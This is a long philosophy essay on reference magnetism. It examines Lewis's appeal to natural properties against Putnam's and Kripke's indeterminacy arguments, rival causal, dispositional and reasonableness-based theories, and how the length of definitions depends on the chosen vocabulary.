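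Still, it is hard to describe what physicists do without some notion of natural properties. Lewis's example is the discovery that neutrinos are not all alike. Physicists found that a natural property distinguishes some neutrinos from others, not just that different neutrinos belong to different classes, which anyone could have worked out without experiments.

### Laws and the one-predicate theory

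Let's suppose that no solid lump of gold or uranium-235 weighs more than a million pounds. The statement about uranium follows from the laws of nature, while the one about gold is true by accident. Lewis wanted to explain this difference without adding any special law-making facts to the world. Some true theories are simpler and some are more informative, and these virtues conflict. An almanac, for example, contains a great deal of information but isn't simple. According to Lewis, the laws are the regularities that belong to whichever true theory best balances the two (or to all of the best ones, if several tie).

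However, a theory's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. For any theory S, however long and complicated, we can introduce a predicate 'F' that applies to everything in worlds where S is true and to nothing in other worlds. The sentence 'everything is F' is then true in exactly the worlds where S is true, and it is as short as an axiom can be. Lewis saw that this trick would wreck his account of laws. If any theory can be made perfectly simple, nothing counts against choosing the most informative one, which includes every truth. Every regularity would then be a law, including the one about gold.

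Lewis's remedy was to compare theories only when the basic predicates in their axioms stand for perfectly natural properties. 'F' doesn't stand for one, and once we replace it with a definition in vocabulary that meets this requirement, the short axiom becomes about as long as S was. Lewis admitted that saying what makes a formulation simple was still a hard and unsolved problem, but no longer a hopeless one. He also thought the remedy explained why physicists discover laws and natural properties together. For example, they posit the colours of quarks in order to state laws that involve them.

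### Eligible referents

Lewis credited G. H. Merrill with the idea of applying this distinction to reference. Merrill, who was not a realist himself, advised realists in 1980 to answer Putnam this way. On Merrill's version, a thing or class is either eligible as a referent or it isn't. Interpretations that use ineligible referents are ruled out, so there is no longer any guarantee that one of the remaining interpretations will make our theory true.

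A strict test of this kind excludes too much, since philosophers do use 'grue' to refer to grue things. Lewis therefore made eligibility a matter of degree. He imagined an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in the sentence he was writing, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Though the object is a mess, he pointed out that he had just referred to it. Among classes, the silver things are more eligible than the metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things. But all of them are far more eligible than the countless classes whose members have nothing to do with one another.

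On this version, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances overall eligibility against the truth of the community's total theory. Lewis needed the balance to explain why people had words for cats, sticks and stars long before they had any for the colours of quarks. If only eligibility mattered, every word would refer to something in physics. But an interpretation on which 'cat' referred to a quark colour would make nearly everything people say about cats false, and the gain in eligibility wouldn't make up for that. Lewis thought it was vague how much each requirement should count against the other, which would leave some moderate indeterminacy. He suspected that undetached rabbit parts are at most a little less eligible than rabbits.

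Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis did not object to sounding medieval, and he replied that physicalists in particular should accept the distinction, since they take physics at face value and physicists claim to have found the elite properties. He also thought Putnam could not dismiss eligibility as just more theory, for the same reason Lewis had given about causal constraints.

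### Counting connectives

Lewis didn't say how to calculate the eligibility of an interpretation, but Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, reconstructs a measure from what Lewis did say. We start with a base language made up of logical words, such as 'and', 'not' and 'everything', and predicates for perfectly natural properties and relations. To define a property in this language, we write a formula that is true, in every possible situation, of exactly the things that have the property. The property's degree of naturalness is the length of the shortest such formula, which in a simple version we can measure by counting connectives. A lower number means a more natural property. We then add up the numbers for the properties that the interpretation assigns to all the words in the vocabulary, and the lower the total, the more eligible the interpretation.

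Suppose that a language has three predicates, 'rock', 'tree' and 'human', and that physicists have found three perfectly natural properties, A, B and C, from which we can define what the three words ordinarily apply to. Suppose also that everything in this world always stands in one circle, and that standing just to the left of something is a perfectly natural relation. A rival interpretation shifts what each word applies to by one place, so that 'rock' applies to whatever has a rock just to its left, and likewise for the other two words. The shift is a permutation, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

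| Word | Ordinary definition | Connectives | Shifted definition | Connectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | it is A and not B | 2 | something stands just to its left and is A and not B | 3 |
| tree | it is A and B and not C | 3 | something stands just to its left and is A and B and not C | 4 |
| human | it is A and B and C | 2 | something stands just to its left and is A and B and C | 3 |
| Total | | 7 | | 10 |

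Both interpretations fit the use of the language equally well, so the shorter one wins, which is the ordinary interpretation, with a length of 7 against 10. The example favors the rival, because one natural relation links each thing to its replacement, so each shifted definition needs only one extra 'and' (which adds one point, or two if we also count 'something'). No such relation links Billy to the Taj Mahal. To define the swapped extension of 'runs', we would need a description in physical terms that singled out Billy, another that singled out the Taj Mahal, and the whole definition of running.

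Williams states the point generally. If the shortest definition of a word's ordinary extension has *n* symbols, the only definition of the permuted extension that we have, in the general case, takes that definition and adds something about the permutation, so it has at least *n* + 1. The permuted interpretation is a parasite on the ordinary one, because we can describe it only by describing the ordinary one and then saying how to scramble it. (Models built on Henkin's recipe are not parasites in this way, so the argument doesn't touch them.)

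This gives us a good reason to expect the ordinary interpretation to win, but doesn't prove that it always will. A permuted extension might have a short definition that nobody has noticed. Suppose that rocks, trees and humans alternate round the whole circle, in that order from left to right. The things with a rock just to their left are then the trees, the things with a tree to their left are the humans, and the things with a human to their left are the rocks. So there is an interpretation on which 'rock' stands for trees, 'tree' for humans and 'human' for rocks. It uses the same three definitions as the ordinary one, its total is also 7, and it makes exactly the same sentences true. Williams mentions two cases where something like this might really happen, the complex numbers and a universe that repeats itself perfectly. He thinks that Lewis could accept a little indeterminacy in abstruse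 mathematics, and that we can be confident our universe isn't symmetrical in that way.

The measure also assumes that 'human' has a finite definition in the vocabulary of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sider raised the worry in 1995 that green and grue might both have only infinitely long definitions, in which case they would come out as equally natural. One could respond by giving up definition lengths and taking it as a basic fact that green is more natural than grue. But an interpretationist needs to rank whole interpretations, and comparing single properties is not enough for that. Williams shows this with three interpretations of 'rock', 'tree' and 'human'. Suppose the first interpretation gives 'rock' its most natural candidate, followed by the second and then the third. For 'tree' the order is second, third, first, and for 'human' it is third, first,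 second. Then the first interpretation beats the second on two of the three words, as the second does the third and the third does the first. Numerical scores remove this cycle because we can add them up.

### Eligibility as simplicity

Williams argues that eligibility follows from things Lewis already believed, and so wasn't brought in just to keep out interpretations he didn't like. In 1975 Lewis held that if several grammars yield the right truth conditions for a community's sentences, the words mean what the best grammar, by our usual standards, assigns to them. He was unhappy with this because it made facts about the meanings of words no more objective than our standards. By 1983 he had worked out an objective standard of simplicity for laws of nature, which can also be applied to grammars.

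Suppose a semantic theory includes the axiom that 'is an atom' applies to something just when it is an atom. To measure the axiom's simplicity by the standard for laws, we have to replace the second 'atom' with a definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. The axiom's length is then the length of that definition plus a fixed amount for the rest of the sentence. Adding up the lengths of all the axioms gives the total from the table, give or take the fixed amounts. So the most eligible interpretation is the simplest theory of what the words refer to, and Lewis gets the balance between eligibility and fit from the way he thought we should judge any theory. The ban on made-up vocabulary is needed here for the same reason as it is for laws. Without it, someone could introduce a predicate 'G' for things with a rock just to their left and write the shifted axiom for 'rock' as briefly as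 the ordinary one, just as 'everything is F' abbreviated a whole theory of physics.

Lewis noticed the analogy with laws but didn't pursue it in much detail, so this is partly Williams's construction. The part about definitions has support in a letter that Schwarz quotes in *Lewis on magnetism*, where Lewis wrote that he was happy to understand imperfect naturalness in terms of definability from perfectly natural properties. He said he had assumed something like this all along but left it out because he had no theory of the simplicity of definitions.

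On Williams's account, a semantic theory is correct because it is the best theory by the standards of simplicity and fit. This explains how linguists can find out what words mean by looking for the simplest theory that fits the data, though Williams concedes that it explains little about how ordinary speakers know what their own words mean. Nobody has said how many extra connectives a theory may use to gain a small improvement in fit, so the account clearly favors one theory over another mainly when they fit the data equally or almost equally well.

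### Adding and quadding

Lewis answered Kripke's puzzle by asking what a person intends to do when they do a sum, which makes the puzzle a question about the content of thoughts.

For Lewis, the content of a mental state depends on its part in a whole pattern of perception and behaviour. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) describes the constraints as principles that people generally do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true, and that they generally form true beliefs about things in front of them. These principles leave many interpretations open. Mary may order a mushroom soup because she wants one, but she may also want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering soup is the way to get it, or want a soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. With enough ingenuity, one can adjust the rest of her beliefs to fit either strange desire.

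Lewis ruled out the mud on grounds of charity, since people have roughly the same basic desires as we do. Naturalness wouldn't rule it out, because mud is no more gerrymandered than soup. To rule out the soup that becomes a kangaroo, Lewis held that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation of a person's mind is the one that gives their thoughts the more natural contents.

The same argument applies to quus as to the kangaroo soup. A person's past sums fit an intention to quadd as well as an intention to add. But adding is a more natural activity than quadding, so the interpretation on which the person intends to add is better, and to have an intention is just to have it on the best interpretation. The person need not have thought about 68 and 57 in advance, or been disposed to answer 125. The intention to add also covers numbers too long for anyone to read out. One could extend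 the argument to people who regularly forget to carry. A function that matched their mistaken answers would be even less natural than quus, so they would still count as intending to add and failing.

This answer depends entirely on addition being natural, and it isn't obvious what makes it so. The perfectly natural properties are supposed to be ones like mass and charge, and we can't tell from a list of those which functions on numbers are natural. Williams simply grants Lewis that addition is more natural than quaddition. Whether quus needs a longer definition than plus depends on the base language, even though Kripke defines quus by mentioning addition and then adding an exception.

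In a 1992 reply to the philosopher John Hawthorne, Lewis dealt with a similar problem about sentences. Some sentences are so long and complicated that no one could follow them, so no community has a convention about when to utter them. Two grammars might match on every sentence people use but differ on these. According to Schwarz, Lewis answered that the most natural extrapolation from the sentences people use fixes the rules of the grammar, and those rules fix the truth conditions of the rest.

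### Newton's 'mass'

Deviant interpretations are philosophers' inventions, but Williams suggests that naturalness settled the reference of a word in real use, 'mass'. He calls something reference-magnetic if a word refers to it rather than to another candidate that would explain the word's use equally well, and if the same happens in all similar cases. He thinks that before the twentieth century, the use of 'mass' fit two quantities equally well: rest mass, which is the mass a body has when it isn't moving, and relativistic mass, which also counts the body's energy of motion.

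Physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, which interests them more than relativistic mass, partly because it doesn't depend on how the observer is moving. If we say that Newton had a theory of mass, we are interpreting him as having talked about rest mass all along. His usage didn't favour rest mass over relativistic mass, so something else must have made it the referent.

Lewis, following Field, counted 'mass' as indeterminate. But he discusses the word a few pages before he introduces eligibility, and his own theory seems to support Williams's verdict. If the two candidates fit equally well and rest mass is the more natural, 'mass' should refer to rest mass.

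It is less clear that naturalness is what makes rest mass the referent of Newton's word 'mass'. Williams points out that a causal theorist might get the same result by arguing that rest mass takes part in causal relations and the combined quantity doesn't. It is also possible that Newton's word never referred to one quantity rather than the other. We report his views in our own language, in which 'mass' stands for rest mass, and this might make it look as though his word did too. I doubt that a closer reading of Newton could settle this, since the example only works if his writings leave the matter open.

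### What Lewis himself held

Lewis's answer to Putnam concerns the referents of words, while his answer to Kripke concerns the contents of thoughts. Philosophers disagree about whether he accepted both. Schwarz named Sider, Brian Weatherson and Robert Stalnaker among those who had credited Lewis with the view that natural properties make better referents for words. Lewis stated this view in his 1983 and 1984 papers, but Schwarz thinks Lewis was showing what someone who shared Putnam's assumptions ought to say, and that he didn't share them himself.

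In the paper on Putnam, Lewis warned that it would be better to start with people's attitudes and go on to language, and said he would discuss language directly only because the same problem would come up for attitudes. In the 1983 paper he remarked that Putnam's picture has room for the language of the encyclopedia but not for the language of the pub, where people's intentions and expectations matter to what they mean. He then turned from language to the interpretation of thought.

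Schwarz also argues that global descriptivism, even with a preference for natural referents, conflicts with the theory of language that Lewis defended both earlier and later. In that theory, conventions attach only to whole sentences, so there is no convention to mean London by 'London'. A grammar only has to give sentences the right truth conditions, and it may assign a set of sets to 'London' if that is the most convenient way to do so.

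Global descriptivism has problems of its own, which Schwarz thinks Lewis must have noticed. A community whose language consisted only of "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining" could use it to tell each other about the weather, but a total theory made up of such sentences would contain far too little to determine what any of them means.

On this reading, natural properties still affect what words mean, but indirectly. The word 'blue' means blue and not some grue-like property because people's beliefs and expectations are about blue, and these ground the conventions for using the word.

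Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree. According to Schwarz, they think Lewis meant what he wrote in 1984. His early work had explained how sentences get their truth conditions but not how words refer, and they think the 1984 account filled that gap. They also cite Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which he says that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires reference magnetism.

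Schwarz replies that the letters fit his reading too, because he agrees that Lewis thought naturalness constrains thought and, through thought, language. He also denies that global descriptivism could fill the gap, because it determines what sentences mean as well as what words refer to, and so competes with the theory of conventions. One could coherently say that conventions fix the truth conditions of sentences and that naturalness then decides between grammars that agree on them, but Schwarz finds this unmotivated. In his earlier draft he asked why the real grammar should be the one with the most natural values and not the second most natural.

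Williams attributes nearly this compromise to Lewis and answers the question. The most natural grammar is the simplest, and Lewis had long held that the best grammar is the one to use, so the second most natural grammar has no more claim to be correct than the second-best system of laws does. Lewis also said, as early as 1975, that it would be absurd to give up the idea that words and phrases have meanings in a community.

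The best evidence against Schwarz's reading of Lewis is a footnote that Schwarz himself cites, from a paper Lewis published in 1993. Any cat coincides almost exactly with countless slightly different lumps of matter, each of which is a candidate for being the cat. Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be referents or objects of thought, and that the more eligible ones win by default if we do nothing to favour the less eligible ones. Schwarz once described the footnote as being only about thought. He now accepts that this was a mistake, but he doesn't think the footnote settles the question.

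I think Schwarz is right about global descriptivism, which Sider also takes to have been only an illustration. But the footnote seems hard to reconcile with the claim that eligibility never applies to words directly.

Whatever Lewis believed, the thesis about words needs its own defence, and Schwarz doubts that we have much need for the thesis. He even doubts that we need naturalness to interpret thoughts. Wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo is stranger than wanting mud, so if we can rule out the desire for mud because people don't want that sort of thing, we can probably rule out the desire for kangaroo soup for the same reason, without appealing to physics.

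## The view that reference is fixed without natural properties

Schwarz thinks that once we count everything speakers do, expect and intend, very little remains for natural properties to settle. Several other philosophers agree with Lewis that words have fairly determinate referents, but try to explain this by causes, dispositions, speakers' own concepts, or what it would be reasonable for a person to think, without ranking the candidates by naturalness.

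### Words that ask for a natural kind

Words for natural kinds seem to be the best evidence for magnetism. People used to call whales fish until, as the story goes, scientists discovered that this had been a mistake all along. If use alone fixed what 'fish' refers to, the word should have referred to whales too. So 'fish' seems to have referred to a more natural class than the one people applied it to.

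Schwarz doubts this story, but thinks it wouldn't support magnetism even if it were true. Speakers know that a fish has to resemble other fish in its biological make-up and ancestry, not just look like them. 'Fish' then means something like 'member of the most natural class that contains these individuals'. Naturalness matters to the reference of 'fish' because it is part of what speakers mean by the word. In an earlier blog post, *Reference Magnetism*, he treated 'tiger' the same way. How people use 'tiger' determines that it refers to a natural class of animals that includes the things they have heard called tigers.

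Speakers may intend a word to apply only to things that share some underlying similarity, but this differs from Lewis's proposal in several ways. Speakers use many words without any such intention. Nobody could discover that a man isn't really a bachelor because he lacks some hidden feature that typical bachelors share. The intended similarity may also be chemical, biological or sociological, and these kinds of similarity needn't all lie on a single scale with physics at the top. And speakers know what kind of similarity they intend. Schwarz imagines introducing the word 'poiu' for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration are a far more natural class, so magnetism might make 'poiu' refer only to them, without anyone knowing it. Schwarz thinks that if people use a sentence to tell each other something, and expect this of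 one another, it can't mean something else.

The 'poiu' example is a problem only if naturalness can outweigh use, as it can on Lewis's view. If naturalness only breaks ties between interpretations that fit use equally well, 'poiu' keeps its stipulated meaning, because the rival interpretation fits use less well. Schwarz concedes that if use did leave reference open, this would support the tie-breaking version, but no stronger one.

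He denies that the remaining ties matter. If several grammars give sentences the right truth conditions, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which is the real one. He is nearly as unconcerned about how grammars interpret sentences too long for anyone to understand. If a grammar had an extra clause on which all such sentences mean that God is great, we would reject the clause, but perhaps only because it is a useless complication, not because we know it is false.

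So Schwarz relies on conventions, and on ordinary assumptions about what people want and believe, to close the sentence-level gap for sentences people actually use. He leaves the word-level gap open and calls it harmless.

However, indeterminacy in very long sentences spreads to short ones. For example, everyone who knows some arithmetic accepts 'The sum of two even numbers is always even'. But if 'sum' stands for a version of quus that gives 5 only for numbers too long to read out, the sentence is false unless the range of 'always' is limited too, as Kripke's sceptic suggested. So Schwarz must either find something in use that fixes this range or accept that it is indeterminate how much people claim when they say the sentence.

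### Magnetism that comes from the thinker

In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, David Chalmers develops the point about natural kinds into a general argument. He agrees that 'gold' refers to the element, and not to a class that also includes fool's gold, partly because the element is more natural. But when people learned the chemical facts, they judged for themselves that fool's gold wasn't gold. Naturalness also matters a good deal for 'mass', less for 'weight' and hardly at all for 'Canberra', as one would expect if its influence came from speakers' own attitudes.

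Chalmers asks whether naturalness could override the judgements of speakers who knew all the relevant empirical facts and had thought carefully about them. If it could, 'Europe' might refer to a rectangle because a rectangle is simpler than the continent's outline, and almost everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. If it could not, the obvious conclusion is that naturalness affects reference only through descriptions that speakers already associate with their words, such as 'the natural kind that plays this role'.

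Lewis's defenders can reply that naturalness never overrules speakers and only settles what their descriptions leave open. They need naturalness to play this role against Putnam, whose arguments apply to all the descriptions at once. Chalmers replies that naturalness would then have to fix the referent of only one word, 'natural', since descriptions containing that word could fix the referents of the others. He finds this result pleasing but odd, but its oddness is too weak an objection to defeat the tie-breaking version of magnetism.

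Chalmers accepts that something other than descriptions must fix the reference of a few basic concepts. For concepts of conscious experience, and for 'I' and 'now', he suggests acquaintance, a direct awareness of the thing. For logical and mathematical concepts, he suggests inferential role, the way a thinker uses the concept in inferences. Other concepts get their referents from the thinker's dispositions to apply them, given a description of the world in basic terms. He admits that 'acquaintance' is an uninformative answer and that the relation may have no further explanation. If there is such a relation, it closes the word-level gap, because a swapped interpretation would assign basic concepts to things the thinker isn't acquainted with.

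The sentence-level gap is harder for Chalmers. Suppose someone means addition but reasons so badly that they accept '65 + 78 = 5'. Their dispositions might exactly match those of someone who means quaddition and reasons well. Chalmers thinks that to distinguish the two, we have to appeal either to how the person ought to reason or to the naturalness of addition. He therefore allows naturalness a limited role of its own where a thinker's dispositions are irrational or don't cover a case.

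### Causes

Causal theorists start from the fact that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Someone who has heard only that Gödel was a logician can still ask when he was born. In lectures in 1970, Kripke suggested that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that goes back to the naming of its bearer. Devitt developed this picture, adding that later encounters with the bearer also help tie the name to it.

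Fodor applied a causal theory to symbols in the mind. A horse on a dark night may cause a person to think 'cow', so a symbol can't refer to everything that causes it. Fodor answered that horses cause the thought only because cows do, whereas cows would cause it even if horses never did. His account of error therefore makes no use of meaning.

Causal theories work best for names and for kinds of things that people perceive. They cannot account for logical words and numbers, for the reasons already given, and they have difficulty with unobserved kinds. Particles that nobody has seen affect instruments, but many other links in the causal chain between the particle and the physicist also produce those effects. Visible things raise a similar problem. Someone who points at a tiger is causally related to a tiger, an animal, and the side of the tiger that faces them. To choose between these, a causal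 theorist may say that the speaker meant to name a species, which is close to Chalmers's view, or that the species is the most natural candidate, which is Lewis's view.

Chalmers poses the same dilemma for causation as for naturalness. Philosophers came to accept causal theories largely because of their judgements about imagined cases, such as one in which Gödel stole his famous proof. This suggests that the causal link matters because speakers already take 'Gödel' to refer to whoever their use of the name traces back to.

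One can also ask why causation, and not the deviant relation causation*, should fix reference. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, recounts Field's answer from 1975. A theory based on causation* defines a relation, reference*, that gives every sentence the same truth condition as reference does. Field thought that both relations are real and that using reference rather than reference* in semantics is a convention, like driving on the left. Such a convention can still be better than its rivals. Drivers could agree to switch sides every day at noon, but this would be perverse, and Williams thinks the same of building semantics on causation*. But if it is perverse because it is needlessly complicated, we need a standard of complexity, and the one Williams considers most fully is length when stated in a language of perfectly natural properties.

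Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, argues that appealing to perception doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose a state of someone's visual system has the function of being caused by one thing's being to the left of another. Take a permutation that gives each thing a stand-in, and let left* relate the stand-ins of two things whenever the first thing is to the left of the second. Then nothing can be to the left of anything unless something is also to the left* of something. Unless causes or functions can distinguish between events that can't occur without each other, the state has the function of being caused by both. On this kind of theory, then, causal facts may settle what a whole perceptual state represents, but not what its parts refer to.

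A causal theory can therefore close the word-level gap for names and perceivable kinds, if causal chains lead to the things themselves and not just to whole events. It doesn't close the sentence-level gap for '+', because addition doesn't cause anyone's answers.

### Sums that no one could compute

Jared Warren tried to answer Kripke's objections to dispositions in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). ('Kripkenstein' is the usual nickname for Kripke's Wittgenstein.) Guardo explains how the answer works in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021).

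Most adults have a simple disposition to answer '12' when asked for 7 + 5. Their disposition to answer '3,997' when asked for 1,091 + 2,906 is complex. They would add 1 and 6 and write 7, add 9 and 0 and write 9 to its left, and so on. If the numbers had billions of digits, they would die before finishing, but for each column there is a small sum that they are disposed to do, including any carry. Warren says that they have a composite disposition to give the answer that these linked dispositions would produce together.

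This is a good reply to the problem of finitude. There are only a hundred pairs of digits, and the carry is always 0 or 1, so two hundred small sums cover every column of every addition. We also don't need to speculate about people with enormous brains, because someone who took over at the billionth column, with the carry written down, would do what they do at the second column.

Warren still has to explain mistakes. He counts only dispositions that meet three conditions:

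- they are general, meaning that the person would give the answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind;
- they are stable, meaning that if the person kept trying, the proportion of other answers would approach zero;
- they belong to normal situations, in which nothing interferes with the person's thinking.

What counts as interference depends on the circumstances in which human cognition evolved and developed. For example, oxygen affects people's answers but doesn't interfere with their thinking, because humans evolved in air that contains it.

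Guardo objects that people have other dispositions too. A sober person, for example, is already disposed to give certain wrong answers when drunk. Guardo asks why the meaning of '+' should depend only on the dispositions that Warren selects. It would be circular to reply that those are the ones that yield correct answers. Guardo thinks Warren has shown at most that if the selected dispositions fix meaning, then '+' refers to addition. Neuroscientists who say that the neocortex stores general knowledge can use evidence from patients with brain damage and images of working brains to explain why they single out that region. Guardo thinks Warren owes a similar explanation and doubts that he can give one.

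Berg (2025) argues in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* that the stability condition doesn't even single out addition. Suppose we repeatedly ask someone for 68 + 57, and they always answer 125. Another rule requires 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and 125 on all the others. The person breaks this rule on 25 of the first 100 attempts and on 168 of the first 1,000. Because primes become rarer, the proportion of attempts that break it approaches zero. So the person's answers count as stable under both this rule and addition.

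Warren could exclude the rule about primes by requiring the closest match to what a person does, since addition matches better. But people make slips, and a gerrymandered function that counts each slip as correct matches better still. To exclude that function, Warren has to rely on his account of interference, to which Guardo's objection applies, or count the function's complexity against it, which is close to what Lewis does.

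According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke also required that whatever makes '+' mean plus should show how a person is justified in answering 125. Composite dispositions don't obviously do this, since nobody consults them before answering.

If Warren's account succeeds, it closes the sentence-level gap for '+' but leaves the word-level gap open. An interpretation could swap the referents of '125' and '5', leave the other numerals alone, and reinterpret '+' to match. The sentence '68 + 57 = 125' would still be true, and the interpretation would fit the person's dispositions to accept sentences perfectly, but '+' would stand for a function whose value for 68 and 57 is the number 5.

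### The most reasonable interpretation

Williams, who had earlier reconstructed Lewis's measure of eligibility, gives an account based on reasonableness in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). As Pautz summarizes it in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, the correct assignment of beliefs and desires to a person is the one that makes them most reasonable, given what they perceive and how they are disposed to act. A reasonable person in this sense is consistent and also forms beliefs that their evidence supports, for example by accepting the best explanation of what they have seen.

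Williams uses this to exclude interpretations like the swap of Billy and the Taj Mahal. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do. On a twisted interpretation of her concepts, she would be explaining what she saw with properties that are unfit to explain anything, which is poor reasoning. The ordinary interpretation makes her more reasonable, so it is the correct one. This closes the word-level gap, at least for the general concepts that people use in explanations.

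Other deviant interpretations match the ordinary one throughout a person's surroundings and differ from it further away. We can make the surroundings as large as we like, even including everything that the person and all their ancestors ever perceived or handled. Williams doubts that causes or functions could exclude these interpretations, and again appeals to reasonableness. This appeal is easy to understand for the soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, because someone who expected the world to change just out of sight, with no evidence for it, would be reasoning badly.

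For '+', Williams says he would begin by defining numbers in logical terms. The number of cups equals the number of saucers just when we can pair the cups and saucers one to one. From this principle we can define every numeral and every arithmetical operation. The sum of two numbers, for instance, is the number of things in two separate heaps of those sizes taken together. The definition contains no exception at 57, so someone whose concept of number rests on it means plus by '+'.

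The sceptic will reinterpret 'pair' and 'every'. Williams holds that we should interpret a logical concept so that the thinker's characteristic inferences with it are good. People who accept that everything is physical will infer that any new thing they come across is physical. This would be a bad inference if 'everything' left some things out, so on the most reasonable interpretation it leaves nothing out. The argument does not rank plus above quus as a property. But it assumes that people's concepts work roughly like this, and Williams expects that much of human thinking is messier.

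Williams's account of 'red' and 'green' comes closer to reintroducing naturalness under another name. He calls properties that are fit to feature in explanations "potent", and says that concepts central to explanation are subject to a kind of magnetism towards them. Whether potency is the same thing as naturalness depends partly on an objection by the philosopher Imogen Dickie. She imagines a world in which a demon, on a whim, knocks about the balls Sally is watching. Colour explains nothing about how the balls move, so redness seems no more potent there than its twisted counterpart. Yet when Sally watches a ball, she is surely thinking about that ball.

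Williams replies that Sally's belief about red balls is false but justified, and that a good explanation needn't be accurate. To defend this, he needs potency to be a feature that a property has in every possible world, whether or not it explains anything there. His example of such a feature is naturalness. But he also explains why naturalness influences interpretation, which Lewis's proposal about words does not. The more natural candidate is favored because good reasoners use natural properties in their explanations, and the correct interpretation treats people as good reasoners. A potent property also needn't have a short definition in physics, since redness is potent and presumably has no such definition.

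Siantonas (2023) revises the theory by replacing reasonableness with knowledge, so that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to know things. But we would still have to explain why someone can come to know much about the future by generalising about green things and not by generalising about grue things.

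## Which language the definitions are written in

According to Lewis, 'green' refers to the green things and not the grue ones because green has the shorter definition. But the length of a definition depends on the vocabulary it is written in. Anyone who ranks referents by length has to say which vocabulary they are using, because a different one can reverse the ranking.

### Green, grue and bleen

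The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced grue in a 1954 book about how we generalise from past cases. In the definitions that follow, *t* is a fixed date and *E* is short for 'someone examines it before *t*'. A thing is grue if it is green and *E*, or blue and not *E*. A thing is bleen if it is blue and *E*, or green and not *E*. We can take 'green', 'blue' and *E* as our basic vocabulary and define 'grue' and 'bleen', or take 'grue', 'bleen' and *E* as basic and define 'green' and 'blue'.

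| Word | 'Green' and 'blue' basic | Connectives | 'Grue' and 'bleen' basic | Connectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | 0 | (grue and *E*) or (bleen and not *E*) | 4 |
| blue | blue | 0 | (bleen and *E*) or (grue and not *E*) | 4 |
| grue | (green and *E*) or (blue and not *E*) | 4 | grue | 0 |
| bleen | (blue and *E*) or (green and not *E*) | 4 | bleen | 0 |

The definition of 'grue' mentions a date when it is written in terms of 'green' and 'blue', but so does the definition of 'green' when it is written in terms of 'grue' and 'bleen'. Someone who had grown up with 'grue' and 'bleen' could therefore object that 'green' is the odd one, and counting connectives won't show which of us is right.

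Lewis's base language contains neither pair of words, but the same reversal is possible there. Williams imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy measures the length of definitions in Lewis's base language. Cate takes a permutation of everything in the universe and replaces each of Sandy's predicates with one for the image of its property under that permutation.

In the circle of rocks, trees and humans, Cate replaces Sandy's A with a predicate A\* that applies to whatever has an A thing just to its left, and she replaces B and C with B\* and C\* in the same way. The shifted interpretation of 'rock' is then 'A\* and not B\*', which has two connectives. The ordinary interpretation needs three, because Cate has to define a rock as a thing with something just to its right that is A\* and not B\*. Her totals are 7 for the shifted interpretation and 10 for the ordinary one,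 the reverse of Sandy's. Sandy and Cate still agree about the truth conditions of every sentence.

The complaint that Cate's theory is needlessly complicated assumes Sandy's measure of complexity. Williams has two further complaints, which he admits also depend on that measure. First, on Cate's theory, a person who says that the ball fell because someone pushed it is talking about the images of balls and pushes, which makes the explanation worse. Second, linguists who look for the simplest theory of their data would have no reason to expect it to be true of reference as Cate understands it.

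Shamik Dasgupta has turned this into a general strategy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He invents "graturalness", which grue has more of than green does. If someone says that naturalness matters because natural properties make things similar, he replies that gratural properties make things "grimilar", and asks why similarity should matter more than grimilarity. Dasgupta uses this to question whether truths about natural properties are more worth knowing than other truths, but one could question their role in reference the same way. According to the encyclopedia, hardly any claim about what is good for its own sake could meet such a demand for explanation, which suggests that the demand is too strong. A follower of Lewis can answer that reference just does depend on naturalness and not on graturalness, as he could say that it depends on causation and not on causation\*.

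### What the invariance theorem secures

Computer scientists have a more exact version of the same problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer print it. (A universal computer can simulate any other computer, given suitable instructions.) Since we can encode a definition as a string, we can measure its complexity the same way. The result depends on the computer, or equivalently on the programming language.

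But it doesn't depend on it without limit. Take two universal computers, U and V. Some fixed string of instructions, an interpreter, makes U behave like V. If we put it in front of any program for V, U prints what V would have printed. The shortest program for U is therefore longer than the shortest program for V by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *s*,

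|K_U(*s*) − K_V(*s*)| ≤ *c*.

This is the invariance theorem. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s. Its main strength is that the constant doesn't depend on the string, so if one string is more complex than another by over 2*c* bits on U, it is more complex on V too.

The theorem guarantees nothing about smaller differences. Kolmogorov thought the constants for "reasonable" universal machines would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be almost uniquely defined. But the definitions of green and grue differ by only four connectives. Even if each connective took ten bits, the difference would be forty bits, which is well within the amount by which two of Kolmogorov's reasonable machines might differ.

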